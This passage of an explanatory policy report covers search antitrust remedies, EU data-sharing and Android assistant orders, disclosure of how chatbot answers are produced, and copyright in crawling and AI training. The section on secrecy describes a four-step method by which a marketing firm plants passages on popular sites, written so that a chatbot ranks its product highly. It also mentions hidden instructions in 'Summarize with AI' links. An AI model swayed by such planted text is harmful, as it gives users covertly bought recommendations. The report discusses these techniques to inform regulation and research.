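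The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its brief on 21 October. The two sides still disagree about what the existing order means. Google told the trial court in October that the government was demanding measures the judge had never imagined (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

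On 23 July 2026, in its first ruling on self-preferencing under the DMA, the Commission fined Google €460 million for ranking its own services above rivals' on the results page. The services include shopping, flights, sports results and, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a solitaire game. Shopping was on the list nine years after the Shopping decision, which suggests that the auction did not fix the problem. Google had 60 days to comply. CER, the European railways' association, and other industry groups welcomed the ruling, but their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) described the practical details of compliance as unresolved. Google has also proposed how it might apply the principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, and talks continue, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million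 for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

### The data that only one company licensed

Google's first attempt to share search data under the DMA shows that a company can follow a rule without changing the market. Google opened its licensing programme in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. By 2026 the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

The reason was mostly how Google protected its users' privacy. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It released figures on a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter. If fewer had, Google combined the figures across device types and then across countries until the count was high enough, or left the result out.

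The 30-user rule removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, but the two rules together removed only 30% to 40% of total query volume. This is because a few popular queries, such as the names of big websites, account for much of the traffic, while most distinct queries come from only one person each. A small search engine already gets the popular queries every day, but it needed the rare ones, which the rules had removed.

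The data was also expensive and, on average, four and a half months old. A company with less than €500 million in European search revenue would have paid about €3.3 million for one full quarterly dataset, and one with more than €1 billion about €9.9 million. Google based these prices on what comparable data sold for, though it admitted there was no obvious benchmark.

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 replaced Google's test with one based on the parts of a query. Google must split each query into "entities", which are single words and items such as names, addresses and phone numbers. An entity is permitted if more than 50 signed-in users have included it in their queries over 13 months. Google must share a query if all its entities are permitted and it is not unusually long.

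One query in the decision is "bus from dundrum to red cow", about a journey across Dublin. Perhaps only one person typed those exact words, so Google's old rule would have dropped the query. It should pass the new test, because many people have used each of its words in other queries. Another example in the decision contains a person's name, a street address and a phone number. Google must drop that query unless more than 50 people have searched for the same phone number.

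The Commission estimates that this test removes 10% to 20% of unique queries. Google must also ensure that each user shares the same location, language and device with a group of at least 1,000 users, and remove account names, IP addresses and the time of day. It must send the data daily, at least seven days after people typed the queries. The data now includes details that Google previously left out, such as how long a user spent looking at a result. The price must reflect Google's cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, and may include a further margin when the buyer is very large.

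Google objected that the method would expose its users, and its engineers said they had identified several people from the data in under two hours. The Commission answered that these were hand-picked worst cases, and that Google had tested the data without the contracts, audits and secure storage that licensees must accept. The Commission's case has a weak spot too. Its outside experts tested how often an attacker could correctly link separate queries to the same user, and the decision corrects their figure for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 from 20% to about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not change the findings.

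Making search data useful to rivals conflicts with protecting privacy whatever the method, because the rare queries that help a rival most also reveal the most about the people who typed them. The Commission has accepted somewhat more privacy risk in return for useful data. It has kept the power to reopen the decision, and a single serious leak by a licensee would probably lead it to reverse that choice.

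To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered a search service there for two years or, if it is newer, have more than €50 million in investment. It must pass an independent audit before it receives any data and every year afterward, according to the European Commission. These conditions will exclude the smallest newcomers, but Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably all meet them if they wanted the data.

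The data has two further limits for AI companies. Google is required to share only the first query of each conversation in AI Mode, although follow-up questions distinguish a conversation from a search. The Commission also concluded that Gemini gives access to Google Search, but left the sharing of Gemini data to further talks. Google has appealed the decision.

### Opening Android to other assistants

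A second decision on the same day dealt with phones. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, where Gemini could do things that rival assistants could not. Users could wake it by voice with the screen off, and it could read the screen, suggest a reply, or place an order through a food delivery app in the background. Rival assistants were ordinary apps with little access to the rest of the phone.

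Google must now open 11 Android features to rivals free of charge, according to the European Commission. They include the wake word, the long press on the home button, background actions in other apps and the small AI models that run on the phone. Google has until 1 August 2027 to do most of this, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Users must consent before an assistant gets access, and Google may require an independent security certificate for the most sensitive features. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services.

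The new decision goes further than anything the Commission ordered for search on Android. The 2018 decision dealt with which apps were preinstalled on phones, while the new one requires rival assistants to work as well as Google's once a user has installed them. It also came much earlier in the market's development, before most people had settled on an assistant.

The order leaves one large gap by not regulating the default itself. Google may not make access depend on being the default assistant, but phone makers can still choose which apps to install and sell the best position. A user who never thinks about assistants will still get whichever one came with the phone, and the American experiment suggests there are many such users. The DMA's choice-screen rule could cover assistants, but only those the Commission has formally designated, and its 2023 list of Google's services included none.

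The remedies that have grown out of the search cases now reach AI products to different degrees.

| Remedy | How far it reaches AI |
|---|---|
| EU Google Shopping decision (2017) | Not directly |
| EU Android decision (2018) | Not directly, though its reasoning about pre-installed apps would apply |
| US judgment (2025) | Bars exclusive deals for Google's AI products. AI companies that plan to compete in search can receive data and syndicated results |
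| EU data-sharing decision (2026) | Chatbots with web search are eligible. Gemini data is still under discussion |
| EU order on Android features (2026) | Made for AI assistants |
| EU self-preferencing decision (2026) | Talks continue on AI Overviews and AI Mode |

### Do the same causes act on models?

User data matters less for a model than for a search engine, but it still matters for the search component the model uses. Developers can train a model on public text and on work they pay people to do, and the UK competition authority saw little sign in 2023 that popularity alone had improved ChatGPT. The Commission's data-sharing decision, however, states that although ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant have innovative models, Google's chatbots are better at searching the web because of the records Google has built up.

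OpenAI may be starting to build its own records of users' clicks and follow-up questions, since its search audience in the EU is growing quickly. If these records improve its choice of pages as clicks improved Google's ranking, OpenAI will gain an advantage over smaller assistants. The effect should be weaker than in search, because people who read a written answer click less. If OpenAI joined Google at the top, the market would be more open than search was, but newcomers would benefit little.

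The evidence on defaults is more hopeful. ChatGPT's search audience passed Bing's in Europe within four years of the chatbot's release, with almost none of the default placements that Google bought. Most of its users sought it out, which rarely happened with search engines after 2005. But ChatGPT had the advantage of being the first product of its kind that most people had seen. People may be much less willing to switch to an assistant that is only slightly better than the one already on their phone.

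Google paid Apple to make it the default search engine. With AI models, Apple is reportedly paying Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Google's Gemini models would underpin the next version of Siri. Apple chose Google from among several suppliers, which looks like competition working. But the deal also puts Google's technology inside the leading assistants on both of the world's main phone systems and, as in search, gives Apple less reason to build its own technology.

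How easily customers can switch depends on who they are. A business that uses a model through a developer's programming interface can often send the same request to a competitor's model after small changes to its code, and many businesses use several models at once. Search engines never had comparable customers. People who use a chatbot as an assistant are closer to search users, but they may be more attached, because an assistant may remember months of conversations and have access to their calendar and email, while a search engine holds little that its users would miss. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran on search with chatbots, so the size of this effect is unknown.

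Model prices have behaved differently from prices in search. Judge Mehta found that Google set prices for text advertisements without considering its competitors' prices and raised them, often by 5% to 15% at a time. Model developers have repeatedly had to cut their prices, but Korinek and Vipra's warning about a race to become the incumbent still applies, so low prices now are weak evidence of what prices will be later.

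Training costs are a higher barrier to entry than the cost of building a search index was, and they rise with each generation of models. But investors have been willing to fund model developers, whereas they refused to fund new search engines once it was clear that Google had bought the channels for reaching users. That refusal, which made search a "no fly zone" for investors, was both a result of the market closing and a cause of it, so a collapse in funding for new model developers would be an early warning that their market is closing too.

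Ownership ties between rivals have no close parallel in the search cases. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon both have stakes in Anthropic, which also rents computing from them. A company that owns part of a rival gains a little when that rival wins a customer, so it has less reason to compete hard. The Justice Department at first asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the request in March 2025. The remedies in the table do not deal with these stakes. If the market closes through ownership and cloud contracts, search regulation offers no tested remedy.

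The evidence suggests that the market for assistants on phones is more likely to close than the market for models sold to businesses. Assistants depend on search data, defaults and habit, which closed the search market. Businesses compare models on price and performance and can switch between them, although only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

### What would settle the question

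The US appeal will show whether a dominant company may keep paying for its position. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that the court takes about a year to decide after a notice of appeal. Google filed its notice in January 2026, so a decision is likely in 2027. The judges will probably uphold the finding that Google broke the law. Even if they accept the government's argument about payments, they are more likely to send the question back to Judge Mehta than to impose a ban themselves. If they exclude AI companies from the remedies, new assistants would lose their strongest American protection.

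In Europe, the simplest measure will be the number of companies that license Google's data. Google must present its prices in January 2027. If fewer than five companies have taken the full dataset by the end of that year, and no court has suspended the decision, privacy rules and prices were not the main obstacles, and the Commission will have to ask whether rivals can use the data at all.

The Android order allows a cleaner test. After August 2027, rival assistants will have the same access to the phone as Gemini in the EU, but not necessarily elsewhere. If the share of Android users who mainly use a rival assistant rises clearly faster in the EU than in comparable countries over the following two years, lack of access was holding rivals back. If it does not, Gemini's default status was probably the obstacle, and a choice screen would be the next remedy to try.

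If a leading developer raises the price businesses pay for an existing model by 10% or more, for reasons other than its own costs, and keeps nearly all those customers for a year, it will have the kind of power that Judge Mehta found Google had in advertising. That is unlikely before the end of 2028 as long as at least three independent developers offer models of similar quality.

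## What can be disclosed about how answers are produced?

People can leave an assistant that favours its advertisers or its owner's other products only if they notice the bias. Search users had the same difficulty, because a list of links shows which pages came first but not why. Regulators have tried for more than twenty years to make search engines explain their results, and have had the most success with advertising.

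### Labels on paid results

In 2001 Commercial Alert, a US consumer group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that seven companies, including AltaVista and Microsoft, were putting advertisements into search results without saying so. According to the FTC's *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies* (2002), 11 of the companies' 12 search sites separated paid results from the others, but some used vague labels such as "Resources" or "Spotlight". The agency's staff cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines charged for prominent placement. The staff recommended no formal action but asked all search engines to label paid placement clearly and to explain paid inclusion, in which a site pays to get into the index.

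A journalist who had covered search since 1996 later complained, in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, that the agency did not seem to be enforcing its guidance. In 2013, FTC staff wrote again to seven general search engines, including Google, and to 17 specialised ones, because paid results had become harder to recognise. The letters mentioned voice assistants, and the FTC expected companies to distinguish advertising clearly whatever form search later took.

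This rule applies to chatbots almost unchanged. It rests on a general ban on deceiving consumers, who assume a ranking is impartial unless told otherwise. They probably assume the same of a product recommendation in a written answer. A label is also easy to add and reveals nothing about how the engine works. The agency took no formal action over the 2001 complaint, but in 2020 it acted against LendEDU, a student-loan comparison site that sold places in rankings it described as objective.

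### The dispute over search neutrality

A search engine can also push a site down for its own reasons, without being paid. In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued that this gave a few companies power over who got heard. Users could not discipline an engine by switching, they said, because people rarely know what is missing from a page of results. Bracha and Pasquale wanted the government to be able to examine ranking decisions, and thought it could do so confidentially to protect trade secrets.

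James Grimmelmann, another law professor, replied in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) that ranking consists of preferring some sites to others, so no neutral ranking can serve as a standard. A site that complains of bias usually wants a higher place, and users may have good reason not to visit it. In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann accepted a narrower duty. An engine could rank pages by any honest judgment of what its users wanted, but should not deceive them about that judgment.

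The EU adopted a narrow kind of search neutrality in the DMA, which bans Google from ranking its own services above those of rivals. Regulators can enforce this rule because they can compare how Google treats its own services with how it treats rivals' services. Neutrality in the broader sense fits chatbots badly, since nobody can say what a neutral answer to "What is the best office chair?" would be. Grimmelmann's duty fits better, because a developer that tells its model to recommend a business partner's chairs and presents the result as impartial advice has deceived the user, whichever chair is best.

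### Rankings as protected speech

Court rulings have made broad neutrality rules unlikely in the United States. Search King sold advertising links on sites that Google ranked highly. Google lowered Search King's PageRank, the score it used to rate a site's importance, and Search King sued. In 2003 a federal judge dismissed the suit, holding that the First Amendment protects a PageRank as an opinion, even if Google lowered the score on purpose.

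In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York supporters of democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine for leaving their writing out of its results in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit. He compared Baidu to a newspaper editor, who may decide what to print for political reasons.

These rulings protect a company's choices, but it is less clear that a developer chooses what its model writes. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated social networks' selection of posts as expression when the networks follow their own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that would hold if a company left the judgment to AI. In 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

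Winning this argument may hurt developers in liability cases. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2024 that if TikTok's recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect the company from liability for them. A developer that had claimed its model's answers as its own speech would find it hard to argue later that they were other people's content.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies disclose. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that would have made online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A US law requiring risk assessments like the EU's would face the same objection wherever it dealt with lawful content. Rules requiring factual labels on advertisements are much less vulnerable to that objection.

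### What the European duty achieved

Since July 2020, the EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation has required search engines to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. Search engines do not have to reveal their algorithms, or anything that would let people harm consumers by manipulating results.

Three years later, researchers working for the Commission checked 300 online services and found that only about a third listed any ranking parameters in their terms, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023). Many relied on words such as "popularity" and "relevance", which describe what a ranking is for but not how it works. In a survey of 1,068 businesses, 10% reported having little or no information on ranking and 42% a moderate amount. The researchers concluded that platforms, businesses and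 search consultants had all got used to secrecy. Only 10 of the 300 services were search engines, so the figures are better evidence about marketplaces and travel sites than about Google.

Google publishes an explanation of how it ranks results, which lists broad factors such as relevance, quality and usability, and says that Google uses anonymised data on how people interact with results. The US antitrust trial revealed far more, because the court could compel documents and testimony. The judge relied on that evidence for his findings on how Google uses records of people's clicks.

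National authorities enforce the P2B Regulation, and for years they did little. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes enforcement involving two companies, neither of which runs a search engine. Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and the travel site Booking changed its terms under a French deadline in January 2026.

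The duty may now disappear, because the Commission's November 2025 package of changes to digital law, the Digital Omnibus, would repeal the P2B Regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands accept removing the parts that overlap with newer laws but warn that full repeal would leave loopholes. Göhsl (2026) writes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would have to amend the DMA first, because it relies on the P2B Regulation's definition of a search engine. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026, while Parliament had not yet settled its own.

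### Secrecy and the people who game the system

One reason companies give for keeping ranking secret is that competitors would copy it. Under European Commission guidelines, quoted in the Commission's *First preliminary review on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2023), a provider cannot withhold the main ranking parameters solely because they are commercially sensitive.

The other reason is that site owners would cheat, as they have for a long time. Early engines read keywords that owners put in a hidden part of the page, so owners filled it with popular terms that had nothing to do with their sites. Google counted links instead, and companies such as Search King began selling them.

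The same contest has started over AI answers. In Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, the example is a company called ErgoChair that wants ChatGPT to name its chair when someone asks for the best one. It hires a marketing firm, which works in four steps:

1. The firm uses a language model to list the many ways people might ask about office chairs.
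2. It writes a passage that closely resembles each question, so that the chatbot's search component retrieves it.
3. It adds text designed to make the model rank ErgoChair highly once it has read the passage.
4. It posts the results on sites that chatbots often cite, such as Reddit, then keeps asking the chatbots about chairs and adjusts the posts according to the answers.

The last step weakens the case for secrecy, because the firm can learn what works by asking thousands of questions, without seeing the system's rules. Secrecy still slows the firm down, but it also keeps the rules from researchers and regulators, who have less time and money for this kind of testing.

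Wen and colleagues worry that a small change in the pages a chatbot retrieves can alter what it recommends to many people, who see one answer and have little to compare it with. They cite a Microsoft report of hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links that steered assistants towards particular companies, and a 2026 incident in China in which chatbots allegedly recommended products that were poor or did not exist.

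The FTC's letters do not solve this problem, because they dealt with money that advertisers paid to search engines. ErgoChair pays a marketing firm, and the developer may know nothing about it. If the firm pays someone to praise the chair on a forum, American law already expects that person to disclose the payment, but a model can summarise the post and leave out the disclosure. Developers could reasonably be required to include such disclosures in the answer, at least where the page states plainly that someone paid for the post.

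### What developers could publish instead

Ranking factors explain very little about a written answer. Outsiders would learn more if developers disclosed five other kinds of information.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation | Whether the developer told the model to favour or avoid a subject, source or product | Habits the model learned in training |
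| Rules on how the model should behave | Whether a strange answer is a fault or a policy | How often the model breaks the rules |
| The searches behind an answer and the pages retrieved | Whether the pages support each claim, and which publishers the model passed over | Why the model trusted one page over another |
| Advertisements and who paid for them | Whether advertisers also do well in the answers | Marketing that firms place elsewhere on the web |
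| Test results | Whether a new version is worse than the last | Performance on questions outside the test |

Two incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok show both the use and the limits of publishing system prompts. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. Reporters could see that the published prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI deleted the line. However, the company later traced the episode to other, outdated instructions that separate code had added.

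OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known published rules for how models should behave. If a chatbot refuses to compare two election candidates, readers can use such a document to tell whether its developer intended that.

Publishing the pages a model retrieved would help a newspaper that suspects a chatbot does not use its articles. It would also help ErgoChair's marketing firm decide where to post. Search engines raised the same dilemma, but the case for disclosure is stronger for chatbots, because a reader's best defence is to check an answer against its sources, and marketing firms already work out which sites chatbots use most.

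Test results are of little use until developers use the same test. In late 2025 Anthropic measured political even-handedness by giving models pairs of opposing requests, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and comparing the quality of the replies. It scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 95% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. OpenAI used a different method and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Both could be right, and neither figure helps a user choose between Claude and ChatGPT. State laws on safety frameworks do not address this problem, because they concern catastrophic risks.

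### The duties that reach ChatGPT in January 2027

The EU's heaviest duties for search engines rely on supervision more than on explaining a formula. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as Vermeulen and Lemoine, Search Engine Journal and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOSE*, describe it, OpenAI will have to:

- assess the risks that the design and use of ChatGPT create, including risks to elections, public health, minors, mental well-being and media pluralism;
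- reduce those risks, for example by changing how the product works or chooses sources;
- undergo an independent audit every year;
- give approved researchers data for studying these risks, and let other researchers collect whatever is public on its interface;
- keep a public archive of its advertisements;
- offer a version of any recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user.

The ad archive will matter soon, because OpenAI announced shortly before its designation that advertisers across Europe could place ads in ChatGPT. The right to collect public data is less useful here than for a social network, because ChatGPT shows an answer only to the person who asked. Researchers will mostly have to put their own questions to it. Approved researchers could request more useful data, such as totals showing which news sites ChatGPT cites and how often people click through.

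Google Search and Bing have had these duties since August 2023, so their record is the best guide to what OpenAI will produce. Both published their first risk assessments and audit reports in November 2024, more than a year after the assessments were due. A group of civil society organisations that read the first reports from all the designated services complained that companies described their safeguards without data showing that the safeguards worked. Mozilla and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, tested the advertising archives in 2024 and found that none fully worked.

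In March 2024 the Commission used its powers to ask Google and Microsoft how they were handling the risks of generative AI, such as invented answers that could mislead voters. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the AI features in Bing. Neither step has led to a fine.

In 2023, without any official access, the European research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing's chatbot about elections in Germany and Switzerland and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. Official access for approved researchers became fully available only in October 2025. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is now using it to study whether AI Overviews harm news sites by taking their readers. Outside testing can reveal wrong answers, but measuring how many readers a publisher lost requires Google's own records.

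OpenAI will probably meet the formal duties on time, as Google and Microsoft did. Whether its reports contain figures will depend on how hard the Commission pushes, and after three years of search reports there is little reason to be confident that they will.

### Neutrality towards customers and neutrality in politics

Two recent American proposals invoke neutrality for different purposes. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes that model developers treat the businesses that build on their models equally. Its main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran by default on an Anthropic model. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic, which also sold a coding tool, cut off the startup's access. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help a competitor.

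Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid unreasonable differences in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including the developer's own products. They would still let a developer turn away criminals or slow down spammers. Customers can measure equal service, unlike neutral answers, by comparing prices and response times. The argument is weakest on whether the rule is needed. By their own figures, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, so a customer that Anthropic dropped could go elsewhere. They reply that even a short lead can become lasting in a fast-moving market, and that a startup may not survive the interruption. The case for the rule would be much stronger if one developer pulled far ahead.

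The other kind of neutrality is political. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order allows suppliers to show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

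Because the government is acting as a customer, the order largely avoids the obstacle in Search King and Zhang. Grimmelmann's objection still fully applies, though. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology, and many people would call removing it the partisan choice. The disclosure part is more useful than the neutrality part, since a published system prompt lets readers of any politics judge for themselves.

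### Testing the answers against the advertising archive

From January 2027 researchers can test in Europe whether advertising in ChatGPT affects its recommendations, a kind of test that was never practical with ranking factors. They could take several hundred products, use OpenAI's archive to see which makers had bought advertising, and ask the chatbot for recommendations every week. If advertisers' products began to appear more often after the advertising started, while similar products from other makers did not, OpenAI would have to explain why. Some advertisers will also be paying firms like ErgoChair's, so the researchers would need to track new posts on other sites to tell whether those posts or the advertising caused the change.

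OpenAI's first published risk assessment will be the other useful evidence. If it follows Google's timetable, it will appear around the spring of 2028. It would be more informative than anything the EU has obtained through ranking disclosure if it included error rates by language and subject, or a list of the sources ChatGPT cites most. If it only described internal procedures, it would repeat the pattern from search.

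The FTC or a state attorney general will more likely than not bring a case over hidden commercial influence in a chatbot's answers before Congress passes a general law requiring developers to explain how they produce answers. The deception law behind the 2002 letters already covers such a case.

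## Who may copy the web, and on what terms?

If developers published the pages behind a chatbot's answer, a newspaper could see whether the chatbot had used its work, but not whether the developer needed permission. Search engines raised that question first, because indexing a page requires copying it. They copied billions of pages without asking and mostly without paying. Courts accepted this as long as site owners could refuse and the results sent readers to their sites.

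### Why courts let search engines copy

A search engine's crawler copies a page by downloading it. The engine then stores another copy in its index and displays part of the page in its results. American search engines defended this as fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

Leslie Kelly, who photographed the American West, sued Arriba Soft because its image search engine displayed small versions of his pictures. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use. Arriba had copied whole photographs, but people used the thumbnails to find pictures, and the thumbnails blurred when enlarged. The judges thought the engine would guide users to Kelly's site rather than away from it.

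Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, had a better argument about its market because it sold thumbnail-sized pictures for mobile phones. In 2007 the same court still sided with Google on the thumbnails, because nobody had shown that any user had put one of Google's thumbnails on a phone. The lost sales were therefore hypothetical.

Google then scanned more than 20 million library books, let people search the full text and displayed snippets of about an eighth of a page. The Authors Guild sued, and its researchers spent weeks running searches but could collect at most 16% of any book, in scattered pieces. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google because readers could not use the search tool in place of the book, though the court wrote that the project tested the boundaries of fair use.

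### The right to refuse

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994. The site owner puts a text file at a fixed address, naming a crawler and listing the folders it should skip. "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /" tells OpenAI's training crawler to stay out of the whole site. The file works only if the crawler's operator obeys it, because it does not block anything.

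Courts gave the opt-out legal weight by treating a failure to use it as consent. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, posted his poems online and sued Google for storing copies. He had known how to prevent this and chosen not to, and a federal judge held in 2006 that he had given Google an implied licence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2010 about an artist who had left her pictures open to image search.

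That reasoning is weaker for models, because an owner's silence can only count as permission for a use the owner could have foreseen. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, records that publishers made this point. They said they had let Google crawl their sites so that it could display and link to their work, and that generated answers go further. OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, after it had trained GPT-4, so owners of older pages never had a chance to refuse.

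Website owners who refuse to let crawlers copy their pages have limited protection in the United States. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented its robots.txt file, because such a file does not control access. A publisher can still sue over the copying itself.

### American rulings on training

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The developer, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. To teach the software which passages answered which questions, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages graded from "great"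 to "irrelevant".

The contractor's staff took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters had earlier refused Ross's request for a licence, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit agreed with the trial court that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross had used the headnotes for a similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

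Ross never displayed a headnote to its users. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge counted that in Ross's favour but gave more weight to the threat to Westlaw's business and to the market for licensing training data. The case therefore differs from Kelly's in how the tool affected the original's sales, because Ross helped law firms cancel Westlaw, whereas Arriba helped people find Kelly's photographs.

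Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks it should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Before the ruling, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) listed three differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's software generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross's product competed more directly with Thomson Reuters's.

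Those differences help developers in some ways and hurt them in others. A novelist's work gets stronger protection than a headnote, but a general chatbot is a much less obvious substitute for a novel than Ross was for Westlaw. The ruling threatens developers most where a model answers the same questions as the reference work or news service it was trained on. It binds federal courts in Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated, but not those in California and New York, which have most of the large suits.

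Two California trial judges reached more favourable results for developers in June 2025. In a suit by the writer Andrea Bartz and others, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and that the company could buy printed books and scan them to train on. He did not excuse Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Buying those books at $20 each would have cost under $10 million. The settlement was a severe penalty for piracy, but it does not make training itself expensive. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training.

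Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against Richard Kadrey and 12 other authors, but only because they had presented too little evidence of harm. Meta's model would not reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria still thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books without copying the originals. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition for authors.

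Chhabria's theory has no precedent in the search cases, since a search index produces no works that could compete with the pages it lists. He acknowledged one difficulty with the theory, which is that the harm comes from new works that infringe nobody's copyright. A higher court has to decide whether that harm counts against fair use.

### Does a model contain what it learned?

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I rejected OpenAI's claim that its models are learning machines and not databases. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs when a user simply asked for them. The court held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights and that this was itself a form of copying. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping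 the works in the model. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stability AI's image generator. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. The cases involved different laws and different evidence. GEMA could show that OpenAI's model reproduced whole verses. Neither ruling was final, because OpenAI could appeal and the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

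Everybody agreed that a search index held copies, so search companies never had to argue the point. If the Munich view that memorised text is a copy prevails, a developer can infringe copyright merely by offering a model that has memorised a song's lyrics. An order to delete the lyrics would be as hard to carry out as a request to erase personal data, because nobody can reliably remove one lyric from the weights. Developers would probably filter the output and buy a licence instead.

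Grounding raises a separate issue because the system acts like a search engine when it retrieves pages and like a rival publisher when it answers from them. Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, sued the answer engine Perplexity over this practice. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) uses the case to survey the claims a website could bring besides copyright infringement, including unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

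Publishers may need those alternatives because copyright protects wording, not facts. If a local newspaper spends months discovering that a hospital hid its infection rates, an AI Overview can report the finding in different words without necessarily infringing the newspaper's copyright. The reader then learns the news without visiting the newspaper's site.

### How many visits have publishers lost?

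People click on search results less often when an AI answer appears. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source inside the summary on only 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Other studies found that click-through rates fell by between 34.5% and 54.6%, according to PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices*.

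These comparisons probably overstate the effect somewhat, because Google's summaries appear more often for questions that a short answer can satisfy. They also cover only the searches that trigger a summary, which were 18% of the total in Pew's data. Halving the clicks on those searches would cut all clicks by about 9%.

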